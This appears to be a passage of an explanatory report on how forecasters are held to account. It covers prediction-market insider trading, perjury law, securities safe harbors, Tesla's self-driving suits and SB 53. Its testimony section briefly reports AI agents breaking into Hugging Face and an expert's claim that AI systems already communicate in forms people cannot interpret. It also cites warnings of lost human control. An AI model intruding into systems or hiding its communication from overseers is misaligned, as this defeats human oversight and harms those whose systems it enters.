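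A contract can also give someone a reason to make a forecast fail. If No shares in the launch cost 20 cents, an engineer who secretly spends $2,000 on them will collect $10,000 if the product is late, and may be able to delay it. Exchanges could limit this risk by capping the size of bets on decisions that a few people control, or by not listing contracts on those decisions. Contracts on economic growth or an election are safer in this respect, because no ordinary trader can change the result alone.

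### Disputed settlements

Traders can manipulate a prediction market without influencing the event itself if they can influence whoever decides the result. In 2025 Polymarket users traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He came to a NATO summit in a matching black jacket and trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. Holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on Polymarket's disputes, and the contract settled as No. Token holders can have money on the contracts they judge, so the system doesn't ensure that judges have no stake in the verdict, which is a basic requirement of accountability.

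On Manifold, the user who writes a question usually also settles it, and could favour one side. Kalshi settles its own contracts but has less reason to favour a side, because it earns fees whichever side wins. It does, however, have a reason to avoid angering its biggest customers.

A contract on Musk's "anything digital" forecast would be even harder to settle than one on a suit. If a registry copied the settlement into an executive's record, that record would be open to the same dispute, so a grader should check the original claim against the evidence instead of relying on the payout.

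### Does informed trading help?

Some economists defend insider trading in prediction markets because these markets exist to collect information, and trades by people with real knowledge make prices more accurate. If an engineer knows in January that a product promised for June will be late, and bets against the June date, the public learns about the delay months before the chief executive would have admitted it.

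That is a good argument when people can use the information. Perez's trades would have made prices more accurate for about an hour before a speech, and nobody needed to know an hour early which words Trump would use. A more accurate price on a secret military raid harms the side carrying it out, because the target can also watch the price.

Insiders also drive out the traders they profit from. Suppose a Yes share is worth 50 cents based on public information, and one trader in five already knows the outcome while the rest buy or sell at random. Out of every 100 traders, the 20 insiders and 40 of the others buy if the event will happen, but only 40 people buy if it won't. When someone wants to buy, there is therefore a 60% chance that the event will happen, so a seller has to charge 60 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, a buyer can pay no more than 40 cents to someone who wants to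 sell. Ordinary traders lose an average of 10 cents a share whichever side they take. If only one trader in 50 were an insider, the prices would be 51 and 49 cents. With too many insiders, the other traders leave, and there is so little trading that a small trade can move the price.

Officials who can trade also have a reason to withhold information from the public until they have placed their bets, and sometimes to change the decision itself. This is the most serious objection for public forecasts, because forecasters would profit from misleading their audience, as the CFTC found that Santos did.

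Companies can get most of the benefit without these problems by running internal markets, as Google and Ford did, and inviting staff to trade on what they know. Employees who do so breach no duty, because their employer asked for the information, but outsiders never see the price. On balance, officials should be banned from trading on public markets, as should anyone whose trade would break a duty of confidence. People who have worked something out from public evidence, however expert, should remain free to trade.

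### The American response

The Senate acted first, unanimously approving a resolution on April 30, 2026, that barred senators and their staff from prediction markets, according to *Accountability Groups to Congress*, a letter organised by the government watchdog POGO. The rule would not have covered Perez, Van Dyke, Spagnuolo or Santos, since none of them worked for the Senate.

Representatives Dina Titus and Ashley Hinson each proposed a similar rule. Roll Call's *Prediction markets put under spotlight by House Oversight panel* (2026) describes a broader bill that would cover the president, vice president, members of Congress and their dependent children, political appointees, and employees of all three branches. A House panel advanced a partial ban on June 24. Another bill, the Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act, would restrict trading by members of Congress and government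 employees.

Much of what these bills target is already illegal. Congress amended commodities law in 2010 to stop federal employees from trading on non-public government information, and the CFTC didn't need a new law to pursue Perez. A flat ban would mainly make enforcement easier, because investigators would only have to prove that an official traded, not what the official knew.

The House Oversight Committee published a staff memorandum on November 13, after collecting nearly 1,700 pages of documents and holding five briefings with the exchanges. In the committee's announcement, reprinted as The Highland County Press' *House Oversight Committee releases memorandum on insider trading risks in prediction markets*, its chairman, James Comer, said he was encouraged by the exchanges' efforts to detect illegal trading. The memorandum recommends that Congress consider restrictions for all three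 branches, from a complete ban to limits on contracts tied to government decisions, according to 品傳媒's *美國預測市場監管戰升溫 CFTC主席批州政府追訴創辦人 眾院擬禁官員下注* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. It also credits the exchanges with discovering most of the reported cases. Kalshi referred both Perez and Santos to the CFTC, but a count of reported cases leaves out any insider trading that nobody detected.

Days earlier, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley had written to the White House counsel to ask what safeguards stop staff from betting on confidential information (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Democrats press White House on prediction market betting by staff*).

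The CFTC finished two rules in the last weeks of 2026. One, announced in November, changes how exchanges report data on event contracts. Exchanges will also have to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). The identity data should make it easier to tell whether an account that bet before a military strike belonged to someone who knew about it, at least on exchanges that the CFTC regulates. Comer's investigation was partly about Americans who reach offshore sites that the CFTC doesn't regulate.

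The CFTC approved the other rule, "Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations", on December 4. It concerns contracts on activities listed in federal law, including war, terrorism and assassination. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) notes that the press release gave no details of the provisions.

It is also unclear how far federal rules will displace state ones. About a dozen states and cities dispute the CFTC's view that these contracts are derivatives under its authority rather than gambling. In August a federal appeals court ruled against Kalshi in its fight with Nevada's gaming regulators, and in November the CFTC and the Justice Department sued the attorney general of Arkansas to stop him from acting against the company. If the states win, exchanges could lose many customers, and the smaller markets would be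 easier to manipulate.

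## Does testimony to legislatures hold witnesses to their forecasts?

A committee of the US Congress can order a witness to appear, put the witness under oath and publish the answers, so forecasts made in testimony are unusually well recorded. But no general rule requires the committee to revisit those forecasts, and the law punishes witnesses for lying, not for being wrong.

Committees also rely mostly on invitations, which people can refuse. On September 30, 2026, the Senate held a hearing about the AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired it, said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

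### What a hearing leaves behind

Witnesses usually submit a written statement and read a shorter version aloud. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's official hearing page, *Rogue AI* (2026), offers the written statements for download. Transcripts are less consistently available. Some committees post a stenographer's version, but the printed record can take months. The Senate Commerce Committee's record of its September 10, 2025 hearing, *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026), has a production date of February 9, 2026. Journalists often use software to produce transcripts sooner. Hendrix (2026) published the automatic *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* on the day of the hearing and warned readers to check it against the video.

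After a hearing, members can send witnesses written "questions for the record". These suit forecasts better than live questioning because the witness has time to define terms and settle on a probability. But the answers can be hard to find. The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the record of a hearing on AI, lists one set of these questions with only a note that it "may be available upon request".

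### What the law punishes

Two federal crimes cover most lies to Congress. A witness commits perjury by wilfully making a material statement under oath that he or she "does not believe to be true". Section 1001 of the federal criminal code covers knowingly false statements even without an oath, but it applies to Congress only in certain settings, such as committee investigations. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty under section 1001 in 2018. He had told two committees that work on a proposed Trump tower in Moscow ended in January 2016, though he knew it had continued for months after that.

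A sincere forecast that fails breaks neither law, because the witness believed it. But a witness who gives a forecast they don't believe is lying about their current belief. Suppose a chief executive testifies, "I expect our model to be safe to release by June," the day after telling colleagues in an email that it can't be. The testimony is a lie even if the model turns out to be safe in June. Without the email, though, a prosecutor would have to prove what the executive privately thought, which is hard if the executive claims to have been too optimistic.

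Careful wording also protects witnesses. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer answered that his company had once had one, and left out his own. The Supreme Court ruled that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads, and that the questioner should have pressed him. By the same logic, a witness asked when AI will replace office workers can avoid giving their own forecast by truthfully replying that many experts expect it within a decade.

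Prosecutors generally have five years from the date of a statement to bring charges, so a ten-year forecast can fail long after they could charge the witness with making it in bad faith. The Justice Department, not Congress, decides whether to prosecute, so officials of the current administration probably have less to fear than other witnesses.

British committees have even milder penalties. They can take evidence under oath but rarely do, and a witness who misleads one risks a finding of contempt of Parliament. In 2016 the House of Commons admonished two former senior figures at the *News of the World* for misleading a committee about phone hacking, but imposed no other penalty. Ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament are expected to offer their resignation. These rules also concern honesty, so they don't apply to a minister whose sincere forecast turns out wrong. Committees could still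 follow up on an official forecast by asking in a report what had become of it. The government normally replies to committee reports in writing within two months, so the committee would usually get a published answer.

### Amodei's warning about biology

In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI might soon make biological attacks easier. He wrote that existing systems could supply some of the specialised knowledge required, "but incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, between July 2025 and July 2026, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers put suitable safeguards in place.

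Unlike most forecasters, Amodei explained his extrapolation. He measured the power of AI roughly by multiplying the number of chips used in training (growing two to five times a year), their speed (doubling every one to two years) and the efficiency of the algorithms (doubling every year). His lowest figures give growth of 2 × 1.41 × 2, or about 5.7 times a year, and his highest give 5 × 2 × 2, or 20 times. The systems he had in mind could therefore have been anywhere from 32 times as powerful (two years of slow growth) to 8,000 times (three years of fast growth). He didn't explain in his written statement how large an increase would be enough to fill in the missing pieces, and it would have been useful for senators to ask. He described Anthropic's research on the danger only in outline, but offered senators a private briefing.

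The condition about safeguards doesn't appear in his spoken testimony as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gave only the early end of his forecast window, "as little as two years".

Early tests gave little sign of danger. In an exercise that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published in 2024, teams using language models produced attack plans that were not measurably more workable than those of teams with only the internet. But in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training. OpenAI took a similar step with another system that July. Both companies called these steps precautions, and neither said that its model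 could supply everything such a person lacks. A model that answers test questions well may still not enable a novice to do the laboratory work.

Amodei's testimony has held up well as a warning, since two leading developers came to treat the danger as real at about the time he said they would have to. It is harder to grade as a forecast, because "substantial risk" isn't a number and the developers did add safeguards, which would normally void a forecast of what would happen without them. But a company can privately test its model without safeguards to find out what it would have been able to do. A committee could ask for those results, preferably from government testers, since Anthropic has a stake in how its chief executive's forecast is judged. The committee would also have to consider models that anyone can download, because users can remove their safeguards.

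It is unclear whether any committee has revisited the forecast. Hawley was well placed to do so because he was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard Amodei in 2023, and he chaired the hearing on AI agents two months after the forecast period ended.

### A 50% chance by the end of 2028

At that hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a chance of about 50% that AI companies will have trained systems to do "the whole research process, not just the coding" by the end of 2028. The estimate doesn't cover superintelligence, which he described as the companies' eventual aim, or the loss of human control he fears would follow.

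A grader who needs a test for the event could start from a comparison that Kokotajlo made. People at these companies are now like managers with AI employees, he said, and after automation they would be like the board of directors of a company composed entirely of AIs. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, defines a related milestone for programming as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A grader could write the same definition for researchers, but no company is likely to put it to the test. A more practical entry might be:

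- Event: for three months in a row, AI systems at a leading developer choose, run and interpret nearly all of its research experiments, while people only set goals and budgets.
- Deadline: December 31, 2028.
- Evidence: the developer's internal logs and interviews with its staff.
- Judge: an outside inspector whom neither the developer nor Kokotajlo pays.
- Probability: 50%, if Kokotajlo accepts this wording.

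The evidence would be the hardest part to get. Kokotajlo told the senators that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got only six days on OpenAI's premises and could investigate only one of several incidents.

Even with perfect wording, this forecast can't show much about Kokotajlo's skill, because a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Senators could have fixed that by asking about other dates. Suppose he had also given a 25% chance by the end of 2027 and a 75% chance by the end of 2031. His average score across the three forecasts would then be 0.125 if automation came between 2028 and 2031, and 0.29 if it came earlier or later.

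They should also expect his numbers to change. The AI Futures Project reported in 2026 that his median date for the programming milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. It tentatively planned to publish updates every quarter. Such revision is good practice, provided the figure he gave the Senate stays on the record beside the new one.

The forecast has some support from outside his group. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a think-tank review, found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, though its conclusions about how much this would speed up AI were less certain.

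Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the same hearing that leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. That is almost the same event with a deadline three months earlier, but Liu reports no probability for it, and "could" is consistent with any probability above zero. Hobbhahn was more definite when Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people can't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he said, meaning that it had already happened. The senators could have asked for evidence that afternoon, because this was a claim of fact.

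### Huang and the smuggled chips

Jensen Huang's testimony on December 3, 2026, shows that a committee can do much more with a claim of fact than with a forecast. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, and American companies need a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the chips to China, and that the hardware was too large to smuggle easily, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025). That November he still denied that anyone was diverting them.

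Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its board's audit committee in June 2026. Her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), quotes Huang's "no evidence" claim and contrasts it with three sets of criminal charges. The Justice Department had announced the first set on November 20, 2025, the day Bloomberg ran a video of Huang's denial. The latest concerned servers worth about $510 million. Warren asked what records the audit committee had received in support of the claim and gave Nvidia until June 18 to answer. A legislative committee could send a similar letter after a forecast fails.

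Huang changed his account at the December hearing. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the senators he did, "regretfully", believe people were smuggling computers that contained Nvidia's chips. He also testified that he had learned in 2024 of a government investigation into whether Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, was diverting chips to China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) adds that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, five months before the November denial. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and an investigation isn't proof, but Huang had said there was no evidence, which is a much stronger claim than saying there was no proof.

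In her opening statement, Warren accused Jensen Huang of lying (full text in YubaNet, *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing*, 2026). Huang said, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, 2026). Perjury law doesn't cover what he told journalists, though securities law may cover what he told investors.

Jensen Huang worded his sworn testimony carefully. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He also stated his belief that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Finding Megaspeed's chips in Shanghai would not show that either statement was false. A prosecutor would need evidence of what Huang or Nvidia believed at the time.

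The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, seems to have had such evidence in mind. In Hendrix's transcript, Scott says he will demand that Nvidia preserve all documents on the matter, however loosely related. The same demand would be useful when a chief executive makes an important forecast to Congress, because the company's internal forecasts would show whether the executive believed it.

### Letters and document requests

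Politicians and members of the public can also demand reasons for a forecast without a hearing. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei on October 5, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) quotes him asking how the company could invite Americans to invest while warning them that its product could lead to their extinction. Moreno cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly" and Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade.

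Moreno objected mainly to the effect of these forecasts on the public, and wanted Amodei to talk about national security instead. He could have tested the 25% estimate by asking what counts as "really, really badly", by what date it would happen, and what evidence would lower the estimate. Criticizing forecasters only for alarming people gives them a reason to say less, whether or not their forecasts are accurate.

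The Senate's records already held a partial answer to Moreno's question. Amodei began his 2023 statement by asking why anyone who thought the risks of AI were so severe would develop it at all. He answered that its benefits could be profound, that America's adversaries would take over if America gave it up, and that the best protections often depend on powerful AI. Moreno, who joined the Senate in 2025, could have started from these reasons even if he doesn't find them convincing.

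In a speech about the EU budget in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but now expected it in 2026. When asked for the evidence under the EU's access-to-documents rules, the Commission pointed to statements by the heads of AI companies, including Amodei, Altman and Huang. That November, a group of scientists published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the claim, which they considered marketing rather than science.

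The document request revealed more than Moreno's letter because EU bodies generally have to release the documents they hold unless an exception applies. They don't have to write a justification that never existed, so a reply with little in it can also be informative. The scientists were right to complain about the sources. Chief executives profit when people expect rapid progress, so an official who repeats their forecasts should say where they came from.

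But a forecast with poor sources can still come true. Two months after the speech, an AI system earned a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, so AI had more than approached human reasoning in contest mathematics well before von der Leyen's date. Whether she was right about reasoning in general depends on what she meant by "approach", which will still be unclear at the end of 2026.

### What a follow-up procedure would need

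No widely known project systematically tracks the forecasts made in congressional testimony, and an expert who testifies once may never be asked about a forecast again. The main exception is witnesses who return often. The chair of the Federal Reserve testifies several times a year, which makes it hard to avoid questions about a failed forecast. In November 2021, Jerome Powell told the Senate Banking Committee that it was probably time to retire the word "transitory", which he had been using to describe inflation.

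Congress could hold witnesses to their forecasts using mostly existing procedures. Within a few days of a hearing, committee staff would identify the forecasts and use questions for the record to ask each witness for a precise event, a deadline and a probability. They would publish the answers with the transcript. Some witnesses would refuse to give a number, and the record should note their refusal.

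Someone outside the committee would then have to keep the list, because members and chairs change after elections, and an election fell between Amodei's testimony and the start of the period his forecast covered. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, seems well suited to this because it already publishes a list of its past recommendations and whether agencies have carried them out. It could grade each forecast when it fell due and invite the witness to reply.

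A list of witnesses' past forecasts would have to cover every witness, including those the majority party invited, or staff would use it only against their opponents. Penalties for wrong forecasts would be a mistake, since most experts testify voluntarily and would either stay away or say only what "could" happen. Before questioning begins, members would need only a page on each returning witness, showing the earlier forecasts and how they turned out.

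## What does a wrong forecast cost an executive or official?

Investors who lose money after a company's forecast proves wrong can sue, which gives them more leverage over an executive than a congressional committee has over a witness. But American securities law, like perjury law, mostly punishes dishonesty rather than error. An executive who is honestly wrong is more likely to face a lower share price, lost credibility or dismissal than legal liability, and those penalties work best for forecasts about the next few months.

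### The safe harbor for forward-looking statements

In 1995 Congress worried that companies were keeping forecasts to themselves because shareholders sued whenever one failed. It created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, the law's term for a company's statements about its own future. The definition in *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code includes financial projections, plans for products and the assumptions behind them.

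Suppose the chief executive of a listed software company says its AI system will handle all customer calls by next December, and it doesn't. If a shareholder sues, a court can consider four questions.

1. Is the statement about the future? "Will handle all calls" is. "Already handles half of them" is a claim of present fact and gets no protection.
2. Does an exclusion apply? The company must already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress also excluded, among other things, statements in formal financial statements, statements made in an initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public), and companies that had come under certain fraud orders in the previous three years.
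3. Did the company label the statement as forward-looking and add "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong? If so, it wins. An executive who is speaking aloud can say that results may differ and refer listeners to a written list of risks.
4. If the caution was inadequate, can the shareholder prove that the executive actually knew the forecast was false or misleading? If not, the company still wins. Proof of carelessness isn't enough.

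Read literally, the safe harbor for forward-looking statements lets a company escape liability for a forecast its chief executive knew was false, as long as the warnings were good enough. Horwich defends that reading in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*. But the SEC has urged courts to consider what the speaker knew about past events, and some judges refuse to call a warning meaningful if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility.

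The safe harbor covers only private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act. Shareholders who get past it still have to prove fraud, and they usually can't demand internal documents, which are the best evidence of what the executive believed, until a judge has accepted their complaint. Shareholders also have to sue within five years of the statement, about the same limit prosecutors face for perjury.

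A wrong forecast is riskier for a company during an initial public offering. Buyers who sue over a false statement in the registration document don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Rose observes in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* that companies going public do not share projections. An AI developer preparing to list its shares therefore has a legal reason to stop forecasting dates at the time investors most want them.

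The Supreme Court separately protected opinions in a 2015 case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company that had said it believed its contracts were lawful. The Court held that an opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council*, 2015). A company can still be liable if it didn't sincerely hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, "I believe our cars will drive themselves next year" could mislead investors if no engineer had looked into it. The statement would not necessarily be misleading if some engineers disagreed, because investors expect some disagreement.

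### Tesla's self-driving claims

Musk's missed deadlines for self-driving cars have tested most of these rules. Shareholders sued in February 2023, alleging that he and Tesla had misled them for four years about the technology's safety, abilities and timeline. A federal judge in California dismissed the case on September 30, 2024. According to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025), which also covers the Tesla ruling, she found that the safe harbor protected the timelines, either because Tesla had added cautions or because the shareholders hadn't adequately alleged that Musk knew the statements were false. She considered the phrase "absurdly safe" too vague for an investor to rely on. Confidential witnesses said Tesla's Autopilot department knew that Musk exaggerated, but she also found their accounts too vague.

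The shareholders appealed and lost again on December 2, 2025, this time under ordinary fraud law rather than the safe harbor (*Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*, 2025). The Ninth Circuit found that at least four of Musk's eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, and that the shareholders had failed to allege that he didn't honestly believe them. The claims about the other statements failed because the shareholders hadn't shown that those statements contradicted what Musk knew at the time.

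The shareholders' evidence included a memo of a March 2021 call, in which an official at California's Department of Motor Vehicles recorded Tesla staff as saying that a tweet by Musk "does not match engineering reality". The judges replied that later evidence couldn't show earlier statements were false. They added that Tesla had never told the regulators the timeline was impossible, only that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". Musk's share sales didn't prove fraud either. By the shareholders' count, he received about $39.4 billion from the sales during the period (Insurance Journal, 2024), but the appeals court noted that he also needed cash to buy Twitter.

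The case ended before the shareholders could question Musk or read his emails, so no court has decided whether he believed his forecasts. The appeals court did not rely on his record of missed dates in its reasoning. That makes sense in a test of honesty, since a person can sincerely make the same mistake every year. But investors would have learned much more from a list of the dates Musk had already missed than from Tesla's warning that the technology was "highly complex".

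An earlier case concerned Musk's 2017 target of 5,000 cars a week, which Tesla missed. Factory staff had told him the target was unreasonable, but their disagreement was not enough to establish fraudulent intent, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*. The trial judge had written that securities laws "do not punish companies for failing to achieve targets", as Shearman & Sterling report.

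The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the self-driving case against Tesla in January 2026 (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026). A newer suit in Texas covers people who bought shares between April 2023 and June 2025 and alleges that Tesla concealed the technology's risks, CFO Dive reports. In April, Tesla asked the court to dismiss the suit, calling the allegations "nearly identical" to those it had already defeated (Ruscoe, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*, 2026). The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

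California's DMV did better against Tesla because it challenged how the company described its existing cars, so it didn't need to prove what Musk believed about the future. In December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, since the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla advertised them and still couldn't (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025)). The judge described a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

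The penalty was mild. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, but the DMV gave the company 60 days to change its marketing instead. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licences, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It then asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the order, according to Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026). That challenge appears to still be open.

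Tesla buyers have a claim about a statement that falls between a description of the present and a forecast. They say Tesla's website has told customers since October 2016 that its new cars contain all the hardware needed for full self-driving. That is worded as a statement about the present, but nobody can confirm it until some software drives the car unaided. It can be shown to be false before then, though. Musk conceded in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had paid for self-driving.

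A judge let thousands of California Tesla buyers sue together over the company's claim about self-driving. An appeals court reversed her on October 16, 2026, because the buyers couldn't show that they had all seen the claim (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). The court did not decide whether the claim was false. The buyers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. If they lose, each would have to sue alone over a few thousand dollars, which few people would do.

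### Companies that overstated their AI

Regulators have punished several companies for exaggerating their AI, nearly always for claims about what it could already do. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but it had not used the data that way. In 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases, when contract workers in the Philippines completed them by hand.

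The advertising company Kubient raised $33 million from investors with materials that praised its AI product. According to Goodwin, the SEC alleged that Kubient's chief executive invented reports of tests on customers' data to justify $1.3 million of false revenue. These cases were relatively easy to prove because investigators could compare what a company said with what it was doing at the time. If Nate's founder had said only that AI would complete nearly all purchases within two years, prosecutors would have needed evidence that he didn't believe it.

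Shareholders can sometimes challenge a forecast by disputing the facts behind it. Apple announced a more capable version of its assistant Siri in June 2024 and postponed it in March 2025. Shareholders alleged in a complaint that year that Apple had no working prototype of the features when it announced them. If true, this would be stronger evidence that Apple misled investors than the missed date, because investors would assume that a company advertising a feature for its next phone had built at least one version of it.

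### False statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, bars companies that train the most computationally demanding AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances (Wilson Sonsini, 2025).

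Legislators added that exemption late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York rewrote its law, the RAISE Act, before it took effect, and the new version closely follows California's.

| Law | Statements covered | Protection for honest mistakes | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Any about catastrophic risk or its management | Good faith and reasonable | $1 million | January 1, 2026 |
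| RAISE Act as first signed | Only those in documents the act requires | Only knowing falsehoods banned | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced |
| RAISE Act as amended | Any about catastrophic risk or its management | Probably the same as California's | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 |

The National Law Review describes the ban in the original version of New York's RAISE Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* gives the old and new penalties. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists the 2027 start date.

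Some forecasts could fall under these laws. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). Any statement about such a risk is partly a forecast. If a company announced that its next model would not help anyone make a biological weapon, but its own tests suggested otherwise, California's attorney general would have a plausible case even if no attack happened.

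However, the law wouldn't cover most famous AI forecasts. Predictions about jobs or superintelligence don't concern catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly" seems to be about AI in general, not Anthropic's models, and nobody has shown that he doesn't believe it. The law does cover exaggerated danger as well as exaggerated safety, so a developer couldn't legally invent an alarming test result to impress investors or frighten Congress into restricting its competitors.

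The exemption in SB 53 is narrower than the safe harbor. A sincere but careless executive can escape a shareholders' lawsuit because carelessness doesn't prove that the executive knew the statement was false. Under SB 53, the same executive would also have to show that the statement was reasonable, so the case would also examine the company's tests and the quality of its reasoning. Courts have not yet decided how strictly to interpret "reasonable."

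Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated whether the ban will make companies say less about catastrophic risk. One replied that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject. Large developers can't avoid it entirely, because the law requires them to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. But it doesn't require forecasts, so the easiest way to comply is to describe current tests and leave out what the next model might do.

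### Share prices, credibility and dismissal

Outside court, the best evidence concerns earnings guidance, in which managers forecast their company's profits for the coming quarter or year. Investors react quickly when results disappoint. In *Earnings Surprises, Growth Expectations, and Stock Returns*, Douglas Skinner and Richard Sloan (2002) found that the shares of fast-growing companies fell much further after profits missed analysts' estimates than they rose after profits beat them. Managers' guidance strongly influences those estimates.

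Investors also remember who was accurate. Amy Hutton and Phillip Stocken found in *Prior Forecasting Accuracy and Investor Reaction to Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021) that share prices moved more in response to new guidance from companies whose earlier guidance had been accurate, especially if the record was long. A manager with an accurate record can therefore persuade investors with a forecast they would discount from someone else. Registries try to create the same effect for public figures, so far with little sign of success.

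Chief executives who make inaccurate forecasts are also more likely to lose their jobs, at least in some companies. Sam Lee, Steven Matsunaga and Chul Park (2012), in *Management Forecast Accuracy and CEO Turnover*, found that chief executives of poorly performing companies were more likely to leave when their forecast errors were larger. This held whether forecasts were too high or too low, so boards weren't just reacting to bad news. The link was concentrated among chief executives with less power over their boards. It may exist partly because chaotic companies are hard to forecast and also tend to replace their leaders, but the pattern fits the idea that directors treat bad forecasts as a sign that a manager doesn't understand the business.

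These penalties distort behaviour too. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed about 400 finance executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research or advertising to meet an earnings target. Managers can also steer analysts towards low estimates. In a typical quarter, about three-quarters of large American companies beat analysts' estimates, which would be very unlikely if the estimates were unbiased.

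The safe harbor's effect on the accuracy of forecasts is less clear. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) examined 523 technology and pharmaceutical companies in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*. They found that more of these companies issued forecasts after the 1995 law, with no clear sign that accuracy had declined. But they studied only the first years after the law, and quarterly results would soon have exposed a careless forecaster regardless of the law.

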